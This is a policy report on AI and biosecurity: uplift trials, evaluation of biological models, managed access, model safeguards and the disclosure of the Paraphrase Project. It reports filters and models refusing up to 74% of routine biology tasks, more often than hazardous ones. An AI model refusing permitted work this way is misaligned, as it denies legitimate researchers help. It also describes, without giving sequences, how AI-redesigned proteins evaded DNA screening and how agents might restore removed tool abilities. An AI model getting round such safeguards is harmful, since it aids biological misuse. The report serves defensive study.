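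How people used the models may explain part of this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

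The trial also shows how experts can share the work. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists advised on the design, considered whether publishing the results could cause harm, and approved publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies have an interest in the result, but the funders had no authority over the design.

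### What the trial leaves open

The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some procedures and not requiring anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, practise with AI for months or ask somebody for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

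People disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, looking at a core task that begins with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

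This is good evidence that people often failed before their practical skills were tested. The 41% probably overstates how well the other participants would have done with better advice, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect future trials could find greater uplift.

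*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial partly supports this. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the internet group taught themselves to do it. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still a substantial barrier over eight weeks.

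Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of a group using AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the new analysis of the models' mistakes, and experts have previously underestimated AI's progress on written tests.

Automation could also change what a novice has to do by hand. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Its developers demonstrated it only on DNA and similar molecules, and did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

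Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. According to METR, the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The same METR researcher proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do. In the meantime, companies would prepare safeguards they could strengthen if a trial gave a worrying result. This approach would not work for open-weight models, which need testing before release.

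### Why biological models need different tests

An uplift trial with novices would reveal little about most biological AI models. Novices can ask a chatbot for help in plain English, but a model that takes in protein sequences and outputs scores is mainly useful to people who already know what to do with them. Refusal tests are also no use, because such a model cannot refuse a request.

The evaluators need to measure the model's scientific performance instead. If the model makes predictions, they can compare them with laboratory results that were not in its training data and with the predictions of existing tools. If it produces designs, they can make a sample of harmless ones and count how many work, as researchers did with the bacteriophages. If the developers plan to release open weights, the evaluators should repeat these measurements on a retrained copy.

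Biologists have to judge how well a harmless test predicts a dangerous ability. A model that designs working bacteriophages may be much worse at designing viruses that infect people, especially if its developers left those viruses out of the training data. Nobody can safely check this by building a dangerous virus, so the laboratory evidence that virologists ask for is hardest to get for the abilities that could do the most harm.

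The National Academies' committee assessed different abilities separately. In March 2025, it concluded that available tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that the harm would probably be local. Tools could also model a few specific traits related to how severely a pathogen causes disease, but limited data and biological understanding kept them from doing this well in general. The committee found no tool that could design a new virus, and no dataset that could train one. It also concluded that AI did not necessarily make designs easier to produce physically.

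The conclusion about new viruses went out of date when researchers used genome models to design working bacteriophages, though it may still hold for viruses that could cause a pandemic.

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy. Officials would keep track of new biological data, because a model usually needs a large, reliable dataset before it gains a new ability. If researchers assembled data that could give models a worrying skill, evaluators would start testing for that skill, in an isolated computing environment if necessary. If a model had the skill, officials would assess the risk and take precautions agreed in advance. Evaluators could then concentrate on a few models without interfering with other biological research.

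A model may gain dangerous skills from data that are not obviously dangerous. Retraining on viral sequences alone was enough to improve Evo 2's predictions of immune escape, so an evaluator who waited for laboratory measurements of that trait would have started testing too late. Occasional tests of broad models would help catch such unexpected skills.

### Agents that use biological tools

Testing a chatbot and a biological model separately can miss what they can do together. The biological model may be too difficult for most people to use, and the chatbot may be poor at design, but an agent built on the chatbot can run the biological model for its user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes two possible harms. Agents might help less skilled people use advanced tools, or they might help experts create something more harmful than they could have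 made before. These call for separate trials with beginners and with experts. METR expects the trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise that users need. They recommend next testing whether agents can design things. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, which the institute worked on with SecureBio, of whether agents can recreate specialised tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private offers less protection than its developers may assume.

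The Forum wants evaluators to test agents and tools together, including whether an agent can choose a suitable tool, complete a long series of steps, or restore an ability that a tool's developers deliberately removed. It based its brief on conversations with experts from its member companies and elsewhere, not on new experiments, and calls its conclusions preliminary. It says that "no single entity" can manage these risks alone, which is true but leaves unclear who should run the tests.

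The AI company is usually in the best position to test an agent together with biological tools. It can download an academic group's protein model if the weights are open, whereas the group cannot obtain a version of every company's agent without safeguards. More than 1,100 biological tools exist, so a company cannot test them all. Biologists and biosecurity specialists could choose a short list of the most capable and worrying ones, and the company could test its agent with them before release. It would need to retest when it improves the agent or when a much better biological tool appears. Developers of the listed tools could tell the companies about major new versions before publishing them, so that the companies can plan new tests.

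## Deciding how to release a model and who may use it

Once the test results are in, the developer must decide who gets the model and in what form. Most releases fall somewhere between "open" and "closed" and combine several measures, although people usually describe them as one or the other.

A developer can also release the parts of a model separately. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) distinguishes the code, the training data and the weights. Other scientists can often judge a new method from the code alone. The code and weights together make up the finished model, and anyone with the code and data can train an equivalent one if they can pay for the computing. A laboratory could therefore publish its code and withhold its weights, but this does little to limit access if the data are public and training is cheap.

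### Open weights

With open weights, users can fine-tune a model (train it further on data for their own task), build it into other software and check the developer's claims. They don't have to apply or wait for access, but they need suitable computers and the skill to run the model, so a hospital biologist who does not program may still be unable to use it.

The drawback of open release is that it is permanent. Writing about general-purpose models in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it. Licences do little to prevent misuse. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

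Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. That burden of proof makes sense for the few very capable general-purpose models they have in mind, but applying it to every biological tool would delay a lot of useful work for little gain in safety.

### Leaving sensitive data out

Evo 2's developers left certain viruses out of the training data to make releasing the model's weights less risky, but other researchers later trained the open model on such data. The omission also made the model less useful to virologists and vaccine developers.

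Leaving data out may not work well even if nobody retrains the model. Many of the experts NTI interviewed in 2024 were sceptical, because developers build these models to handle cases missing from the training data. In one test, the developers of OpenFold, an open recreation of AlphaFold 2, removed broad groups of protein shapes from the training data, and the model still predicted those shapes fairly well. But when EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of its open protein model, the model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses.

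These results are compatible. All proteins fold by similar rules, so a model can learn folding from harmless proteins. The effect of a mutation on a particular virus probably depends more on details that a model could learn only from related viruses. A developer who filters the data should therefore test whether the worrying ability is gone. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, considers filtering effective only when the developer also controls access to the weights.

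### Hosted servers and screening

A developer can instead keep the weights and let people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The developer can then log requests, limit their number and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello argue that this can also make a tool available to more people, because users don't need powerful hardware or much technical skill. Researchers who want to alter the model lose the most, although some APIs allow limited fine-tuning. Someone also has to pay for the server for as long as people use the model.

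Hosting a model makes it possible to screen users' requests. In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer describe a method that NTI developed for tools that design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. The software converts the target into numbers that reflect what the protein does, then compares them with a database of targets that could be dangerous to bind. Screening the target is easier than screening the finished design because the target is usually a known protein, while the design may resemble nothing in nature.

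Many medicines also work by binding to important human proteins, so this kind of screen could stop a drug developer. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the screen with a programme for trusted users, which would let a verified cancer laboratory continue after the screen flags its work. Their method is at a very early stage, its database needs more work, and it covers only one kind of design tool. If a developer built it into an open model, users could remove it.

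### The disputes over AlphaFold 3 and AlphaMissense

When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, Google DeepMind offered the model only through a server. Users could submit at most ten jobs a day and model only a fixed set of small molecules. The paper contained pseudocode, an outline of the program that cannot be run, and even the peer reviewers did not get the code itself. Rivera recounts that researchers objected in an open letter to the journal. They argued that nobody could evaluate the model properly under these limits, and that other teams would waste time and money rebuilding it, as had happened with AlphaFold 2.

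Google DeepMind later relaxed the terms. Anyone can use a version on the server, and researchers with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

The company had taken a different approach in 2023 with AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a change to a single amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. It published the predictions but did not release the weights. A geneticist can therefore look up a patient's mutation, but a researcher cannot run the model on anything else.

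The Rosetta Commons survey found that many protein designers doubted the safety reasons for such limits. Their doubt was understandable because the limits could also protect a commercial advantage. The safety concern could still be valid, and Google DeepMind did publish an assessment of AlphaFold 3's misuse risks and its precautions. A clearer explanation would have separated the safety and commercial motives. Barring companies from downloading the weights does little for biosecurity, while blocking certain viral designs might do more.

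A developer can also release nothing. This gives the most control, but outsiders cannot use the model or check claims about it. It may also only delay access to the model's capabilities, because another team can build an equivalent or somebody can steal the weights. Withholding a model makes most sense when it has a serious capability of concern and nobody can supervise its use.

### Managed access: who checks whom

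Managed access is a middle option between a public server and no release. Carter and Butchello's framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026, is the most detailed version for biological AI models. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. The framework sets out the checks a user should pass at each of four levels of risk, with lighter checks if the model stays on a supervised server.

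| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses able to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
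| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data about their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Applied strictly, the framework would change common practice substantially. A broad genome model such as Evo 2 appears to belong at level 2 or above, especially since researchers have shown that some of its bacteriophage designs work. Its developers could then have offered API access to everyone, but would have had to vet people before letting them download the weights.

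The developer, or a platform that hosts the model, checks prospective users. At level 2, a registration form might be enough, with an automatic check of an email address or phone number and some evidence that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the checker confirms the person's identity by video call or official document and looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. At level 4, the checker also examines the project, perhaps by asking for a grant document or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers already check customers in similar ways, and for hazardous orders they often ask for more, including a biosafety officer's signature.

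Small laboratories would struggle to keep managing access to a model for years, because even a simple registration system needs someone to run it after the student who built it has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms, which could check users consistently and host many models in one place. Their interviewees warned that these platforms would be expensive, and that some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use one run by the US government. One interviewee said that some researchers might not want to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

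Letting universities vouch for their staff can also reduce the work. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that research institutions already vet people through hiring, training and ethics review, so a model's host can rely on this vetting instead of guessing users' intent from their requests. All of Us, a US health-data programme, works somewhat like this. The researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its users, and the researcher takes training and passes an exam. The researcher then describes each new project but does not have to apply again. Rivera recommends this "passport" approach for sensitive data.

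These checks can confirm who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. An approved scientist could misuse a model, share an account or pass on downloaded weights. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello suggest a signed licence that forbids sharing, or a protected computing environment from which nobody can export the weights. The protected environment is the stronger safeguard, since a licence works only if somebody notices a breach and can act on it.

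### Researchers whom the checks leave out

The signs of legitimacy that reviewers look for tend to favour established, well-funded institutions. A biologist at a two-year-old laboratory in Malawi may have a personal email address, no publications under the laboratory's name and an employer that reviewers have not heard of. A reviewer in Boston might approve a student at a famous university in a minute and leave the biologist's application unanswered, though none of these facts makes her more dangerous.

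*Know Your Scientist* does not much help legitimate users who have no institution or formal collaborator. It assumes that nearly everyone with a legitimate use has one or the other, because a design needs laboratory testing before it has any practical effect. That is true of people who make proteins, but less true of a retired scientist, an independent programmer who improves the software, or a student whose university has no agreement with the host.

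Carter and Butchello allow for these cases by accepting several kinds of evidence. An applicant without an institutional email address could show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to review the information, and another stressed that access should be free or cheap. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its own AI system. It wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get what they need, under clear and objective criteria set in advance.

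A human reviewer can recognise a good laboratory with an unusual background that fixed criteria might exclude, but can also reject it out of prejudice. Publishing the criteria, giving every rejected applicant a reason and having a different person hear appeals would limit that danger. The host should also record approvals and waiting times by country and type of institution, so that it can investigate if, for example, applicants from African universities wait six weeks and those from American ones wait two days.

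API access can also help these researchers. A laboratory whose computers are too slow to run a huge model gains little from permission to download it, but could use it through a browser.

### The case for lighter measures

Rivera made the main case against managed access in a September 2025 paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US organisation for researchers who engineer biological systems. Rivera concluded that managed access was not the most appropriate control for the biological design tools of the time. Few people agreed on how anyone might misuse these tools, so developers could not know which ones to restrict or whom to keep out. But managed access would clearly burden honest users, because academic groups would need servers and staff that their grants do not cover, and their colleagues would find it harder to check or improve the models.

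Simple rules for choosing which models to restrict also work badly. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold 3 was above that threshold, while RFdiffusion, the forerunner of RFdiffusion3, used about 1/645 as much computing and was far below it. Yet RFdiffusion designs new proteins, an ability that Rivera thinks could create more hazards than predicting protein structures.

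Rivera proposes that government agencies first define the threats and the worrying capabilities. Meanwhile, the government would improve DNA synthesis screening, restrict only the most sensitive data, and expand computing at national laboratories so that academics could host a high-risk model there if they built one. The plan is proportionate and puts much of the cost on the government instead of small research groups.

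The argument depends on current tools being fairly weak, and Rivera expected riskier ones soon. The paper listed the reliable generation of viral genomes that can replicate as one capability to monitor. Researchers have since built bacteriophages from AI designs. This falls short of that capability, because most of the designs failed and none could infect people, but it makes it harder to assume that managed access can wait.

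NTI and Rivera disagree less than their conclusions suggest. NTI's framework leaves very low-risk models fully open, and NTI has said that managed access can be aimed at the most powerful models. Rivera accepts managed access for high-risk models. They differ mostly about the middle of the risk scale, where even a short registration form would be new for many academic tools. A form takes little time to fill in, but it would deter few determined people, and the host would have to maintain it for years. For a level 2 model that outsiders could easily rebuild, the form probably isn't worth the trouble. It makes more sense if the developers hold unusual data, or if they expect the next version to be much more capable, since they would already have a working system when they release it.

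An international group led by University Medical Center Mainz took a similar middle position in November 2026. It recommended identity checks and tiered access to sensitive pathogen data but warned against blanket restrictions, according to idw's *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026).

### One general-purpose model, two products

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models already run their own servers and user accounts, so they can manage access more easily than a university laboratory can. They also have more to manage, because schoolchildren, doctors and virologists all use the same model.

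Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for risky requests, passed them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to do harm. The company expected to block many harmless questions, but accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped halfway through a task.

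In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model still could not be used for professional biology research. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure in its announcement for those it missed, so outsiders know less about any loss of security than about the gain in convenience.

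Anthropic offers professionals a separate product, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2 with more permissive biology safeguards.

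The split lets Anthropic sell the model widely without giving every user the same help with biology. But anyone who got past the public version's safeguards would reach abilities that Anthropic means to reserve for approved organisations. The split also moves the decision from which requests to answer to which applicants to approve, so the points above about unfamiliar institutions apply here too.

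OpenAI has comparable arrangements. It offers a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible organisations, and it also runs a programme that gives some customers a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the company still blocks help with weapons and monitors use. OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Only selected institutions with service agreements are eligible, and they request an application through their account representative. A small laboratory that is not already such a customer has no obvious way to apply.

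### When safeguards block the wrong requests

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards distinguish legitimate from dangerous biology. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents. Of these, 61 were routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 were invented requests that looked ordinary but contained a hazard that an agent could find only by analysing the attached data.

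The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work.

Most of the refusals came from the company's filter, which can block a request before the model processes it. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (the correlation was 0.91). This suggests the filters were reacting to alarming words in general. Making such a filter stricter would catch more hazards but would also block more honest work.

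The test was designed to be hard on the filters. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs. The percentages therefore do not show how often an ordinary biologist gets refused. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them. The models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are older than Fable 5.2. Even so, the study is good evidence that a high refusal rate does not by itself mean good security.

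Letting the model think about the biology might help it recognize hazardous tasks. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and it is uncertain because the filters blocked so many requests that few reached the agents.

Wintermute and colleagues think that a public assistant and a service for verified scientists should have different standards, which supports the Fable and Mythos arrangement. But a company that relaxes its filter for approved users will probably also miss more of the concealed hazards, so it should keep monitoring what those users do.

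### A sequence for deciding

A developer can work through these questions in order. Most biological AI models will need only the first one.

1. Does the model have a capability of concern that people cannot already get elsewhere? The review before training and the later tests should answer this. If it does not, release the weights openly and say briefly how you know.
2. Can you remove the capability without spoiling the model's main use? If so, remove it and test again. If you still want to release the weights, have someone try to restore the capability in a secure setting. If they succeed easily, treat the model as though you had never removed it.
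3. What do honest users need? Ask a sample of them. If most want predictions, an API will serve them. If many need to fine-tune the model, consider an API that allows it or a protected computing environment.
4. What is the lightest check that would reduce the specific risk you found? A registration form may discourage casual misuse. It would not stop someone with a university email address and harmful plans, so a more dangerous model calls for a review of each project.
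5. Who will be shut out? Before launch, run some real applications from small, new and foreign laboratories through the checks. If you use a filter, test it on routine work as well as on hazardous requests, and publish both error rates.
6. Who will pay for and run all this in three years' time? If you have no answer, look for a platform or a national laboratory that can host the model. Until you find one, publish the method and keep the weights.

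Starting with tighter access is better when the answers are uncertain, because a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. A temporary limit can become permanent by default, so the developer should set a date for reconsidering it and name the evidence that would lead to wider access.

The developer should publish its reasons on the day of release, whichever option it chooses. For example, a company that has built a model for designing gene-therapy viruses and offers it only through an API could explain that the model might help someone design viruses that evade immunity, that two outside specialists reviewed the test results, and that filtering the data did not remove the ability. It would list the purpose of each limit, such as security for the checks on users and revenue for the fee charged to companies. It would also tell applicants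 what evidence they need, how long a decision takes and where to appeal, and promise a review in 12 months. If some test details were too sensitive to publish, the company would say so and name an outsider who had read them.

A protein designer who suspected the company's motives could then object to the fee without dismissing the security checks.

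## Reporting a weakness and publishing sensitive results

A researcher who discovers that a safeguard does not work has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to publish. The best-documented example is Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, in which AI researchers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists repaired a weakness before announcing it.

### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was helping to organise the Seattle summit on protein design and wanted a concrete case to put to attendees. He and Bruce Wittmann, another Microsoft scientist, found that proteins redesigned with AI could get past some of the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

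The first outsiders the two scientists told were people who could fix the problem. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they approached the leaders of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large DNA suppliers, and asked them to run the designs through their screening systems. Microsoft names only these two at this stage, while The Tech (2025) reported that four suppliers took part.

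Horvitz and Wittmann then showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that a biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, advised against distributing the paper.

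Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such flaws, and set up a group modelled on a computer emergency response team. The project's 12 contributors came from eight organisations, including the two suppliers, developers of screening software, a university and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked whom the group could safely tell. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This rule sensibly avoids keeping secrets from people who could work them out anyway, but a skilled person can still have bad intentions. A group that copies it should also ask what each new member would contribute to the repair.

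Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a first fix within one or two weeks. However, the initial study had used only one toxin, and software updated to catch one example can still miss others like it. The group therefore tested 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The confidential work took ten months in all.

Around July 2024, the group told the whole International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. Competing DNA suppliers agree on shared screening practices through the consortium, which now has more than 40 member companies and organisations in 10 countries.

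The public heard later, when a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, came out in December 2024. *Science* published the final paper on 2 October 2025. Wittmann said the team wrote the original paper within a month and then spent one and a half to two years working out what it could responsibly include.

### An outside body to hold the data

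Publication took so long partly because the experts disagreed. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that others could build defences, and some thought such information should never be public. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, described the review at a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said that reviewers' opinions depended on their own tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious could have an outsized influence because authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied.

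When the paper was submitted to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The team then went through the material again to judge how much each part would add to what someone who wanted to do harm could already do with public tools. As a result, it published more than it had in the preprint and sorted the rest into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the code.

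IBBIS holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants give their identity, their intended use, and their affiliation or an explanation of why they have none. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms, while rejected applicants receive reasons and can challenge them. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the arrangement also covers when to make material public as risks fall, and who would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. *Science* accepted the plan, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

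The main advantage is that Microsoft does not decide who may check its own work. The separation is only partial, because Microsoft paid for the programme and Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS, co-wrote the paper. IBBIS could reassure sceptics by publishing how many people apply, how many it approves and how long they wait. Other research groups may find the model hard to copy, since few can afford an endowment.

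### Whether the repair has held

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of the repaired software. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. The third missed too many hazardous sequences, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Alternative versions from the providers of those last two tools performed better.

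A separate laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether redesigned proteins still work. It suggested that current AI tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both keeps its function and evades detection by the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired software is effective against widely used design methods.

This is encouraging, although many of the people who ran the 2026 test work for companies that make or use the software. They also reported wide differences between tools, and they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design improves. Software that judges what a sequence does, instead of what it resembles, is not yet ready for use. Diggans would like the exercise repeated every six months, since the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper appeared. Ideally, a group with no stake in the software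 would run it.

### What biology can borrow from computer security

The project is based on a practice called coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to whoever maintains it, and the two agree when to make it public. The delay gives the maintainer time to protect users, and a deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report.

Microsoft waited until suppliers had widely adopted the repair before going public. That worked because the suppliers wanted to fix the problem. If a company were reluctant, an open-ended delay would remove much of the pressure to act, so the person who finds a weakness should normally agree on a publication date with the company and extend it only for a stated reason.

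Screening tools tend to share weaknesses, because a new biological discovery or a problem in a public database can affect all of them at once. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi contrast this with typical computer security flaws. Someone who reports a weakness to only one company may therefore leave its competitors exposed, and if that company announces the weakness, attackers could learn of it while the others still have it.

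Repairs can also take longer to protect people. The first software update in the Paraphrase Project was quick, but an update only helps at suppliers that screen their orders. Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology* reports Microsoft's view that screening is still largely voluntary and uneven. When laboratories keep the promise to buy only from suppliers that screen, the other suppliers have a commercial reason to start. If the weakness lies in people's immunity, the repair might be a new vaccine, which takes far longer than two weeks.

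In computer security, the rule is to publish a weakness once a repair is ready. That rule does not help with a fact about how a virus spreads, which cannot be repaired, or with a flaw in an open-weight model, because nobody can update every copy. In these cases, the finder has to decide whether to publish the dangerous part at all.

Defenders usually have more time to respond to a biological threat, because causing harm requires laboratory work. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* explains that dangerous biological abilities will probably emerge gradually, with no clear threshold, so the person who finds a result may not know whether it is serious enough to report. Software researchers can often find out by running the attack on their own machine, but Diggans pointed out that nobody can do the same with suspect proteins.

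It may also be unclear where to send a report. For screening software, the closest thing to a body that receives reports is the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which IBBIS hosts. SBRC has helped to coordinate responses to the Paraphrase study and at least one other, has written agreements for sharing sensitive data, and is setting up a permanent working group. Its members are more than 30 organisations, including all the major providers of screening tools. But in its 2026 funding appeal, *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, SBRC listed three moderators and said that its money would last until the end of the year. It asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 to continue through 2027, which is very little for an organisation that DNA suppliers and regulators in several countries rely on.

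The SBRC works on DNA screening. Someone who finds a dangerous ability in a university's protein model has no equivalent place to report it. Developers could partly fill this gap by putting a contact address on each model's download page, naming the person who reads the messages, and promising not to punish people who report problems in good faith.

### Ordinary papers, data and models

Most sensitive results will appear in an ordinary manuscript, dataset or model that somebody wants to share, with no emergency response team to handle them. Individual participants in the National Academies workshop proposed what each group involved should do. Their proposals, described below, are not formal recommendations.

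| Who | What participants wanted from them | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Assess risks before starting, share narrowly at first, and widen access as the risks become clearer | Many have never had training on misuse |
| Institutions | Train researchers, and help them decide which data to share well before they submit a paper | Guidance on sharing results is less clear than guidance on doing the research safely |
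| Funders | Require risk assessments, reward responsible sharing and help to pay for controlled access | They know less about a project than the people doing it |
| Data repositories | Control access to sensitive material, and watch for advances that make old data more dangerous | Extra security costs money |
| Preprint servers | Pay more attention to risk when screening papers, and send worrying ones for further assessment | Staff need a clearer idea of what to worry about |
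| Journals | Act as a last check, with expert review of worrying papers | Authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere |

Some data repositories, preprint servers and publishers already screen submissions. Dryad, a data repository, has people check every submission and refers authors to more restricted repositories when it decides not to publish their data. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for dangerous material and closely examine the more worrying ones. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee for papers with dual-use concerns. As of the workshop, it had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds.

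Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist who described that committee, thought publication was "way too late in the process" to stop anything. He had seen this in a dispute that began in 2011, when two research groups submitted papers on bird flu viruses they had modified to spread through the air between ferrets. Imperiale sat on the US advisory board that initially recommended withholding details of the mutations. The experiments were already finished and the papers written, so the board could only argue about the text. A World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of the value to public health, and the journals and authors did not follow the board's initial advice.

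The workshop discussion left it less clear who should act earlier. Many participants wanted researchers to take more responsibility for how they share their work. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad objected to making researchers build the system for controlled access, and Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected government funders to look to research institutions for guidance. If everyone waits for someone else, the decision will keep falling to journal editors. Funders could prevent this by asking for a short sharing plan with each grant application. The university would review the plan along with the project's other risks, and a journal would later ask to see the record. Gibson also suggested that researchers formally register their risk analyses so that they could list them on a CV and have a career reason to do the work.

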